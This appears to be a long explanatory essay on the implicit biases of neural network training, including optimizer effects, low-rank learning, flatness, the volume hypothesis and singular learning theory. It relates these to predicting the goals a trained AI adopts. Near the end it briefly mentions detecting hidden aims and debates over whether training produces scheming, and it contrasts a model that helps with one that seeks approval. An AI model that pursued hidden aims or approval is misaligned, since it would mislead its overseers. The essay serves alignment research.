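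Whether the choice of optimizer matters depends on the strength of the cues. If the camera registers yellow with strength *c*, gradient descent gives the conflict case a score of *c*² − 3, and sign descent gives it *c* − 3. Both carts go to the bay when *c* is below about 1.73, and both go to the closet when it is above 3, so the optimizer changes the destination only between those values. This may be why experiments give conflicting results about its importance. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), for example, networks trained with several different optimizers relied on the simplest feature.

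### Learning one pattern at a time

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, one per layer, with no non-linearities in between. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W, so adding layers doesn't expand what the network can represent, but it does change which solution gradient descent finds.

A table of film ratings might have most of its entries missing. If every viewer's ratings are a multiple of one common list, the table has rank 1. If each viewer's ratings are a mix of two lists, such as one for comedies and one for horror, it has rank 2. Many completed tables would match the known ratings, and a network biased toward low rank will fill the gaps using as few lists as it can. The table is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly each underlying pattern contributes to it.

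Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how a singular value σ of W changes in a network with N layers:

dσ/dt = −N (σ²)^(1 − 1/N) ⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of W, and u and v are the directions that define the pattern. The final factor measures how fast the loss would change as the pattern gets stronger. With one layer, the factors in front of it equal 1. With more layers, patterns that are already strong grow faster. Suppose one pattern has strength 0.1 and another 0.001, and strengthening either would reduce the loss equally. They grow at the same rate in a one-layer network, but the stronger one grows 100 times as fast with two layers and about 460 times as fast with three. The derivation assumes infinitely small steps and layers that start balanced in size. The layers are roughly balanced when all the weights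 start near zero.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give a case simple enough to solve completely. A two-layer network learns a matrix whose patterns have strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and each begins at a tiny strength α. After time t, the network has learned pattern i to strength

σᵢ(t) = αμᵢ / (α + (μᵢ − α)e^(−2μᵢt))

If the true strengths are 3 and 1 and α is one millionth, the first pattern appears at around t = 2.3 and the second at around t = 6.9. At t = 4, the network has learned the first to a strength of 3.00 and the second to only 0.003. If training stopped there, the network's output would barely reflect the second pattern.

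Researchers had conjectured that gradient descent from very small initial weights minimizes the sum of the learned matrix's singular values. Arora and colleagues found that when they trained the network on few of the matrix's entries, it reached a solution with a larger sum but a lower effective rank. Li and colleagues then constructed a counterexample to the conjecture. They argue that gradient descent instead behaves like a greedy procedure that finds the best solution of rank 1 and raises the rank only if that solution does not fit the data. This procedure doesn't always find the lowest possible rank, so even for a linear network we may need to follow the course of training to know the result.

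Later work brings these results closer to practice. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) identifies periods in training when the network closely matches the best approximation of a given rank. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies networks whose layers scale each input separately, and analyzes training with finite steps, including those of SGD, instead of infinitely small ones.

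A few theorems also cover networks with a non-linear layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a linear boundary separates the data, a network with one hidden layer relies mainly on the features that define this boundary, even if many complex features would classify the data more robustly. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a related result for some data that no linear boundary separates. It also suggests that training a network to a very small loss may strengthen the bias and make the network harder to fine-tune.

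### How Muon changes the order

Muon, a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train V4, largely removes this order of learning. Before each step, it sets all the non-zero singular values of each layer's gradient matrix to about 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyzed a simplified version in deep linear networks. There, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, with pauses in between, while simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and so finishes the weakest first. This makes it faster, but training no longer passes through a series of simpler solutions.

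The optimizer's effect on which of two competing cues a network follows depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, adding to every image a bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They then tested it on images in which the pixel pointed to a different digit. The network trained with SGD mostly followed the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. But when they made the pixel much brighter in training, SGD learned the pixel first, and the network trained with Muon was better at recognizing digits without the pixel.

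They also tested whether networks find a rule that several tasks share. In one task, a linear network received four numbers in seven different codes and had to send the same answers to any of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and output. The network trained with SGD worked on all 49, while the one trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations but did poorly on the rest. In another task, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD it could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it could not. These experiments each ran in minutes on a single chip, so they don't establish that Muon makes large language models worse at finding shared rules.

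Muon would still send the four-cue cart to the yellow closet. The cart's weights form a matrix with a single row, which has only one singular value, so simplified Muon changes the length of the weight update but not its direction. The weights therefore remain proportional to (2, 1, 1, 1). Adam and Muon both weaken gradient descent's bias toward whatever is strongest, but they can lead to different choices because Adam evens out individual weights and Muon evens out patterns that involve many weights.

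### Step size, noise and flatness

Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, so it departs slightly from the smooth path of steepest descent. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that it stays closer to the smooth path for a different loss:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The added term penalizes places where the gradient is large, and the penalty grows with the learning rate η. It arises because gradient descent uses the gradient from the start of each step, while a smooth path would follow the gradient as it changes. The penalty accounts for this difference to second order in η.

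We can check this with the one-parameter network whose loss is (2*w* − 6)². From *w* = 1, one step with learning rate 0.05 reaches 1.80. In the corresponding time, the smooth path reaches 1.66 on the original loss and 1.76 on the penalized loss, so the penalized loss gives the closer match.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the best solutions in place, but it can change which of them training reaches by altering the path training takes. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that outputs *abx*, where *a* and *b* are its parameters. Every pair with the right product fits a single training example. The penalty is proportional to *a*² + *b*², so a higher learning rate leads to a pair with smaller values. But all these pairs compute the same function, so the choice between them doesn't affect the model's behavior.

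In larger networks, the route training takes can affect behavior. Barrett and Dherin found that higher learning rates led to better accuracy on new images and to flatter solutions, where the loss rises slowly as the parameters change. Adding the penalty directly to the loss also improved accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty was partly responsible for the improvement. Their theorem covers moderate learning rates and steps computed on all the training data. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the method to Adam and to training in small batches.

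*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano et al., 2026) shows that SGD does not always favor flat solutions, although many researchers had concluded that it does. This matters to the volume hypothesis because flat solutions tend to fill more of parameter space. At low learning rates, SGD approximately minimizes the loss plus a penalty like Barrett and Dherin's, averaged over the small batches. Where the full loss is lowest, the batch gradients average to zero, but if the labels contain errors or randomness, each batch still moves the parameters a little. SGD therefore drifts toward solutions where these movements are small, and such solutions need not be flat.

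Suppose a network has two outputs. Its sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is roughly the sum of each output's sensitivity to the parameters, measured by squared gradients. The size of the fluctuations is the same sum, but with each sensitivity multiplied by the variance of the noise in that output's labels. If one solution has sensitivities of 4 and 4, and another has 1 and 10, the first is flatter, with a sharpness of 8 against 11. If both outputs have a noise variance of 1, the first also fluctuates less. But if the variances are 9 and 1, the fluctuations are 40 for the first and 19 for the second, so SGD favors the second even though it is sharper.

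Xu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks. SGD finds the flattest solution only when the noise is equal and independent across outputs, and if the noise is uneven enough, the solution can be arbitrarily sharp. When they switched a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on all the data, it stopped becoming sharper, which supports their explanation. Uneven noise also produced sharper solutions in small non-linear networks, including transformers. The noise in language is probably uneven too, because words like "the" are often much easier to predict than nouns or verbs. The theory assumes stable training at a low learning rate, so SGD might favor different solutions at higher rates.

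This result also concerns parameters more than behavior. All the best solutions in the linear model give the same outputs on the training inputs, and if those inputs vary in every direction, they give the same outputs everywhere. Which of these solutions SGD selects could affect how the network responds to later changes in its parameters, but it can't change what the network pursues.

### From solutions to goals

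The margin theorems predict behavior, and for the four-cue cart they come close to predicting a goal, because they predict whether it will steer toward yellow or toward the bay when the two are in different places. As with the first cart, this worked because the inputs were labeled. In a deep network, the earlier layers construct the features that the later layers use, and training changes both.

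Soudry and colleagues say their theorem applies to the last layer of a multi-layer network if the earlier layers stop changing and their output makes the classes linearly separable. It also applies when only one layer is trained, as long as the loss goes to zero and the network's units eventually stop switching on and off. When all the layers of a non-linear network change together, many different solutions can share the same maximum margin, and researchers have no general way to say what functions those solutions compute. Deep linear networks are easier to analyze. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) explains that a preference for small weights across all the layers becomes a preference for low rank in the product of the layers' weight matrices.

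We cannot yet predict a model's goal from these theorems. For example, a language model might learn to help its users or to win their approval. To apply the margin theorem, we would need to find the features in the network that correspond to help and approval, measure their strengths, and know that those strengths will not change. To apply the rank results, we would need to know which aim uses fewer patterns. Nobody has shown how to work this out from the definitions of the aims, and the answer probably depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Anyone who argues that the model will learn the simpler aim must also specify the optimizer, because in the cart example each way of measuring the weights gave a different simplest solution.

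Quintin Pope suggests getting past the same difficulty with the neural tangent kernel by studying pretrained language models, because pretraining has probably made meaningful behaviors easier for them to learn. The kernel can sometimes rank tasks by how easily a network will learn them even when it predicts overall performance badly, so rough measurements might be enough. But researchers would first have to identify which of the functions it ranks amount to deception or the pursuit of power.

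## How much of parameter space each solution fills

Researchers proved the theorems about margins and rank by following training step by step, which they can do only for simple models. An alternative is to ignore training at first and work out how often a network with random parameters would compute each function. If training tends to find the functions that random parameters produce most often, we can predict what a network will learn without following each step. Researchers have argued for several years about whether gradient descent does this.

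### From parameters to functions

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the map from each setting θ of a network's parameters to the input-output function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, most of the networks in this section use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If the units in such a network have no parameters besides their weights, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next doesn't change any output.

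If we draw θ at random from some distribution P_par, such as the one that developers use to initialize the network, the probability of getting the function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P_par(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when θ computes f and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of parameter space that f fills, weighted by how likely each setting is.

A single unit with two weights is small enough to work out in full. It outputs the sign of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and we draw each weight independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. With the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), there are eight conceivable ways to label them:

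| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Weights that produce this labeling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Both positive | 1/4 |
| − | − | − | Both negative | 1/4 |
| + | − | + | *w*₁ positive, *w*₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| + | − | − | *w*₁ positive, *w*₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| − | + | + | *w*₁ negative, *w*₂ positive and larger in size | 1/8 |
| − | + | − | *w*₁ negative, *w*₂ positive and smaller in size | 1/8 |
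| + | + | − | None | 0 |
| − | − | + | None | 0 |

The two weights are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the labeling depends only on the point's direction from the origin. All directions are equally likely. Both weights are positive in a quarter of them, and each of the four mixed labelings covers an eighth of the directions. The last two labelings are impossible because two numbers with the same sign can't have a sum with the opposite sign.

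Suppose the training data consist of one example, a plus on (1, 0). This rules out half of the plane. The labeling with three pluses fills half of what remains, and the other two possible labelings fill a quarter each, so a random unit that fits the data gives a plus on (1, 1) with probability 3/4. If all eight labelings were equally likely, the probability would be 1/2, and the training example would not help predict the label of the new input. If only the six possible labelings were equally likely, it would be 2/3. So this unit generalizes a little without any training, and the amount depends on both which labelings it can produce and how much space each one fills.

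The volume hypothesis extends this reasoning to real networks. Under this hypothesis, gradient descent finds solutions that generalize mainly because they make up most of the volume of parameter settings that fit the data.

### Why likely functions are simple

The case for expecting simple functions to fill more space comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Nobody can compute it in general, so researchers use an approximation, K̃. Valle Pérez and colleagues start from a bound that Dingle and colleagues published in 2018 for a wide class of input-output maps. If we choose the input at random, the probability of the output *x* satisfies

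P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(x) + b)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*. If *a* is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about 1,000.

This is because a likely output has a short description. Anyone who knows the map can work out each output's probability and give likelier outputs shorter code words, as Morse code gives E a single dot. An output with probability 1/1,024 then needs a code word of about 10 bits. If the map takes few bits to describe, the map and the code word together make a short program for that output. A complex output has no short program, so it can't be likely under such a map.

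The converse doesn't hold, because a simple function may still be rare. The two-weight unit produces + − − an eighth of the time and never produces + + −, though the two labelings are about equally simple. The bound also doesn't prove that a given map favors some outputs over others. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that a biased map's bias will follow the bound, but they have to test by experiment whether neural networks are biased.

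Ard Louis's group at Oxford brought this idea to neural networks from work on how genotypes map to phenotypes. The shape an RNA strand folds into depends on its sequence, and many sequences fold into the same shape. Random mutation therefore produces some shapes far more often than others, and the bound predicts their frequencies well. The proposed replacement for biological analogy therefore comes from biology itself, but unlike the argument about fitness and contraceptives, it concerns which variants arise before selection acts on them. It also meets Quintin Pope's demand that the same cause operate in both cases, since the same mathematics applies to any simple map that sends many inputs to one output.

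### Random networks and trained ones

To measure the bias, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions from those inputs to that output. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the *r*-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7 *r*), so the most common one turns up about once in 89 tries. If all functions were equally likely, none would have appeared twice. By this rule, the most common function is 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest, although the researchers could observe only the top of that range. All the frequent functions were simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well a string compresses when we replace repeated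 pieces. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results but did not always classify the same functions as regular. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made very little difference.

The network generalized well when trained on simple targets and badly when trained on complex ones. The bias therefore helps only when the task has a simple answer, as many real tasks probably do.

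All this describes untrained networks. To apply it to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the settings with zero training error roughly uniformly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested that assumption by comparing two probabilities. One is the chance that random parameters compute *f*, given that they fit the training set S:

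P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit the training data S. P_SGD(*f* | S) is the probability that SGD, trained on S from random initial parameters, ends up at *f*.

No experiment can compare functions on every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a chosen test set. For each setup, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a two-class problem, stopped each one after its first error-free pass through the data, and counted how many networks computed each function. Drawing random parameters until some fitted the data would have taken far too long, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

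The two probabilities were close across several architectures, across datasets of images, film reviews and radar data, and across Adam and other variants of SGD. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude among the functions that fitted the training data, and SGD found the few functions with a high P_B. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias, and that the optimizer, batch size and learning rate have smaller effects.

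This is good evidence that SGD avoids functions that random sampling would almost never produce, but weaker evidence about which of two fairly likely functions it will find. SGD could find one of them ten times as often as random sampling would, and the difference would hardly show on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. That difference would still matter a great deal if one function made the AI seek the loading bay and the other made it seek yellow.

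According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues showed in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity. They also pushed networks into a chaotic regime, in which slightly different inputs can lead to very different outputs. This weakened the simplicity bias and made generalization worse, which suggests that the bias helps cause good generalization.

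### Guess and check

Training networks without gradient descent separates its contribution from the architecture's more directly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this by guessing in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all the training examples correctly, and otherwise drew again. They named the volume hypothesis and reported that the guessed networks classified new images about as accurately as networks trained with SGD.

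Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, because a function that labels images at random will get 32 two-class examples right only about once in four billion tries. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). Their network had more than 10,000 parameters and could fit the training images perfectly while mislabeling all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not guarantee that a guessed network would generalize.

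As with linear classifiers, larger weights can lower a network's loss without changing any of its decisions. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalized the weights and compared guessed networks with SGD-trained ones only when their normalized losses were similar. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But a tendency to reach lower losses may be part of SGD's own bias, in which case matching the losses removes some of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

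Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with starting parameters between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for such a network. These values produce large scores, so as soon as the network classifies its training examples correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein obtained 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% from the large starting values and 96.3% from the smaller ones that practitioners normally use. Guessing reached 82.8% with the large values and did no better with smaller ones, because the overall size of the weights doesn't affect which class the network chooses.

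The two-weight unit can reproduce this effect. If we train it with the usual classification loss to give a plus on (1, 0), training raises *w*₁ but never changes *w*₂, because the second coordinate is zero. If *w*₁ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, it reaches 3 after about 220 steps. If *w*₂ came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it is above −3 in 99.9% of cases, and the unit then gives a plus on (1, 1). Random sampling gave a plus only 75% of the time. If we instead train in tiny steps and stop as soon as the unit gets its example right, it gives a plus on (1, 1) 62.5% of the time. Very large starting weights have nearly the same effect as stopping early, because if *w*₁ starts out negative, training is very unlikely to raise it enough to outweigh a negative *w*₂.

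A function can therefore fill a lot of parameter space without being a likely result of training. The labeling + − − fills a quarter of the space that fits the example, but if training continues long enough, almost every starting point in that quarter moves out of it. The probability that SGD finds a function depends on how many starting points lead to it, which can differ greatly from how many settings compute it.

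Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Making it wider improved SGD's accuracy but hardly affected that of guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making it deeper reduced the accuracy of both, which they attribute to the architecture. They conclude that functions as good as those SGD finds take up only a small part of the parameter space that fits the training data.

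By their figures, volume still accounts for most of the networks' improvement over chance in this experiment, and SGD's own bias adds the rest. With two classes, a network that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. A typical network that fits the 16 images is right 82.8% of the time, about 70% of the way from chance to SGD's 96.3%.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have long had to measure regions too small to hit by chance, such as the rare arrangements of atoms that have very low energy. Their Wang-Landau algorithm also works on networks. It takes a random walk through parameter space while keeping an estimate of the volume *g* for each combination of training and test performance. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time in the largest regions. To prevent this, the algorithm accepts a move from one combination to another with probability

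min(1, g(old) / g(new))

After each step, the algorithm raises its estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there. If one region is a million times larger than another, the walk visits both equally often only when their estimates also differ by a factor of a million. Once the visits are even, the algorithm makes smaller corrections until the estimates settle.

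*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to four kinds of task. It treated the parameters as the positions of atoms and the loss as energy. Entropy, as in physics, is then the logarithm of the volume, here the volume of parameter space, so the highest-entropy networks at a given training loss are the typical ones. In all four tasks, these networks did about as well as networks trained with SGD, or better.

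One task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals of points, given 40 training points. Typical networks did much better than SGD in all eight versions. Another task used 250 handwritten digits and a network with 362 parameters. At a training loss of 0.04, a typical network classified about 76% of new digits correctly, compared with 68% for a network trained by SGD. Typical networks also predicted house prices better than SGD did. The two were nearly equal on a chemical task that used a pretrained language model, where only a small network on top of the language model was varied.

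Yang and colleagues checked the result for digits by simulating the network as a physical system at low temperature. Its accuracy on new digits slowly rose toward 76%, even when they compared only moments with almost the same training loss. This makes it unlikely that the advantage comes from an error in the volume estimates.

The advantage of typical solutions over trained ones shrank as the networks got wider. On another spiral task, the paper compared networks with layers of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 units, using Adam because SGD did much worse. At 1,000 units (more than a million parameters), typical solutions were no longer better than trained ones. The journal version (2026) also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. Large language models are far wider than any of these, so the result gives little reason to expect random sampling to beat gradient descent in them.

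In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tried to reconcile these results with Peleg and Hein's. They noticed that guessing had done worse than SGD in experiments with at most 32 training examples, while typical networks had done better than SGD in experiments that mostly used more data. To cover the range in between, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm on ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Each parameter in their networks was essentially limited to +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting parameter settings. Even so, some runs took more than 600 hours.

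The base network used for the results on handwritten digits had about 76,000 parameters. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training data at each step.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | Its lead, in points | SGD's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 6.7 |

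Pakman and colleagues ran the same comparison with a deeper and a wider network and with pictures of clothing. In every case, the lead of gradient-based training was smaller at 600 images than at 30, although it grew between 300 and 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons. The lead never disappeared, and the smallest at 600 images was 5.4 points. They conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data accumulate.

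Part of this decline could come from measuring the advantage as a difference in points, since both methods make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for a difference. Measured as a ratio, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So the claim that gradient training's advantage shrinks with more data is well supported for SGD in this network, but for full-batch gradient descent it depends on whether the advantage is measured as a difference or a ratio.

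The amount of data also can't be the only reason the earlier studies disagreed. Yang and colleagues used 250 images of digits and found that typical networks led SGD by 8 points, while Pakman and colleagues used 300 and found that SGD led by almost 12. Yang and colleagues' network had about as many parameters as training images. Pakman and colleagues' network had about 250 times as many parameters as images, and each parameter could take only two values. Any of these differences could matter, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time at this scale.

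Pakman and colleagues also argue that simplicity bias is the deeper explanation and that the volume hypothesis follows from it. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data as well as on the network, so we can't say in advance which regions of parameter space are the good ones. The functions that random parameters tend to produce, however, depend only on the architecture and the distribution of its parameters. Even if the solutions that generalize well fill the most space, a forecaster can't use that to predict a network's behavior without already knowing what good generalization would look like.

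### The volume around a trained network

No method that explores the whole of parameter space is practical for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume around one trained network at a time. They start from the network's parameters, choose a random direction, and search for the distance *r* at which the network's behavior has changed by more than a small fixed amount. They measure this change by the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. After repeating this for many directions, they estimate the volume as

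volume ≈ cₙ × (average of rⁿ)

where *n* is the number of parameters and cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. The method counts only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region.

When *n* is in the millions, raising *r* to the power of *n* means that a few long directions contribute nearly all the volume, and a random direction almost never lines up with them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 10 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the rest. The distance to the edge in a random direction is nearly always about 1.41, but a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of about 3.16. The typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 350 orders of magnitude.

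Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing long directions more often and then correcting for having done so. Adam's running average of each parameter's squared gradient helps identify these directions, because parameters with small gradients tend to be those that can move a long way without changing the network's behavior. They can tell whether a change to the method has helped, because a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. The method is very unlikely to overestimate by a large factor. For example, the chance that an estimate is too large by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is at most 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. They don't know how far their best estimates still fall below the true value.

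They also replaced ordinary volume with probability under the distribution used to initialize the network. Some parameters, such as weights attached to pixels that are always blank, don't affect the network's outputs on the test inputs. Because these parameters could take any value, the ordinary volume would be infinite.

By one estimate, randomly initializing Pythia 31M, a small language model, would produce a network that behaves nearly the same as the trained one about once in 10^360,000,000 tries. The volume of parameter space with nearly the same behavior as the model shrank throughout training, as we would expect if the model was learning more and more that a random network wouldn't know.

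A more useful test compares two networks that both do well on their training data. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume, even when they measured its behavior only on the ordinary training images. For much of training, though, it occupied a larger one, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning. So a larger volume suggests better generalization only when the networks being compared have learned about equally well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) also found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that poisoned networks tend to occupy less volume, although which solutions are largest depends on the amount of training data.

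Although these results are consistent with the volume hypothesis, Scherlis and Belrose think its strongest version is probably false for real networks. In that version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which means that the probability density of ending at θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) e^(−L(θ))

where ρ is the initial distribution and L the loss. Two networks with the same loss would then differ in probability only because of ρ. There is a version of gradient descent with carefully chosen added noise that does sample in this way, but it would have to run for an unrealistically long time.

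Ordinary gradient descent also fails to match the posterior within a single valley of the loss. For example, the loss θ₁²/2 + θ₂² is twice as steeply curved in the second direction as in the first. If both parameters start from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior's spread in θ₂ is 82% of its spread in θ₁. Under gradient descent in very small steps, the spread in each direction shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the curvature, so by time 5 the spread in θ₂ is 0.7% of the spread in θ₁. Random noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this, but SGD's noise is stronger in steeper directions.

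Parameters within one valley may compute nearly the same function, so this failure need not affect behavior much. Scherlis and Belrose therefore defend weaker versions of the hypothesis. One holds that the chance of ending in a given valley is proportional to its volume, however the probability is spread within it. Another starts from an identity that holds for any two regions A and B with low training loss:

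log [P(A) / P(B)] = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (average density in A / average density in B)

Here the density measures how much training has concentrated networks in a region compared with random initialization. The weaker claim is that the volume term is usually larger than the density term. When A fills much more of parameter space than B, this claim would be enough to predict that training will produce A. When they fill similar amounts, the volume term is small and the optimizer's biases could easily outweigh it.

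### Volume and the cart

In the four-cue cart from the previous section, the two solutions fill similar volumes. Suppose we draw its four weights at random from the same bell curve and keep only the carts that always choose the loading bay in training. The training input is (2, 1, 1, 1), and the repainted warehouse gives (2, −1, −1, −1). These directions are about 82° apart, so a fraction 1 − 82/180, or about 55%, of the weights that give the first a positive score also give the second a positive score. Those carts would go to the yellow closet and the other 45% to the grey bay. But if a cart starts with zero weights, the optimizer still determines which one it goes to.

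The 55% also depends on the distribution we draw the weights from. If the weight for yellow came from a bell curve twice as wide as the others, the figure would be 74%. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the distribution hardly mattered in their network, but they changed it for all the parameters together rather than for one input alone.

The bias toward one solution may be much stronger in larger networks than in this cart, since the volumes of their solutions can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. But the experiments with guessing and with the Wang-Landau algorithm scored networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data, and such a test would not distinguish a bay-seeking cart from a yellow-seeking one. To learn which goal fills more space, researchers would have to sample networks that earn full reward in training and then observe them in situations where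 the goals conflict. They could do this for a very small agent using guess and check, but none of these studies included such an experiment.

For larger systems, researchers could train one example of each goal and compare the volumes around them. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements will eventually help detect hidden aims, and other writers have used volume in arguments about whether training will produce scheming. But their method measures the volume of networks that behave almost exactly like one example, while a goal usually covers many patterns of behavior. Among two-weight units that give a plus on (1, 0), the labeling + + + fills twice as much space as either + − + or + − −. Someone who compared it with only one of these would conclude that a plus on (0, 1) is twice as likely as a minus. The two together fill as much space as + + +, so a plus and a minus on (0, 1) are equally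 likely.

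## How the preferred solution changes with the amount of data

A goal that fills a lot of parameter space may fit the training data slightly worse than one that fills less. For example, a cart that steers toward yellow might be right in 99 episodes out of 100 and wrong in the one where the bay door is grey. Whether a learner should settle on this rule or on a more complicated one that always finds the bay depends partly on how much data it has seen. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory has a formula for this tradeoff in an idealized Bayesian learner, but researchers disagree about how much the formula reveals about SGD.

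### What the learning coefficient measures

Many changes to a network's parameters make no difference to its outputs. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a dead ReLU unit, whose input is always negative. The unit always outputs zero, so the weights that carry its output to the next layer can take any value. Classical statistics assumes that each parameter setting gives different predictions and that the loss is bowl-shaped around the best one. Neural networks break these assumptions, and statisticians call such models singular.

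The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much freedom the parameters have around a particular solution. Consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε gets smaller, their volume shrinks roughly as

volume ∝ ε^λ

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses that are both zero at the origin. For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and its λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks to a hundredth of its area, but the region around the axes keeps about a third of its area.

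Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits we need to specify the parameters each time we halve the allowed error. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that we can specify its parameters loosely. For a bowl with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2. In straightforward cases, each direction in which the parameters can move without changing the loss lowers λ by 1/2. For example, the model that outputs *abx* has two parameters but a λ of 1/2 instead of 1, because only their product matters. λ differs from flatness, since a steeper bowl has less volume at every ε but the same λ. The volume shrinks at the same rate as ε falls, however steep the bowl is.

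### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for every parameter setting, called the prior. After each example, it multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that this setting gave to the example. If the loss L is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, *n* examples multiply the weight of a setting by e^(−*n*L). Adding up the weights in a region of parameter space and taking the negative logarithm of the total gives the region's free energy, F. The learner favors the region where F is lowest. Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions and for large *n*,

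F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*

Here L is the loss of the best solution in the region and λ is that solution's learning coefficient.

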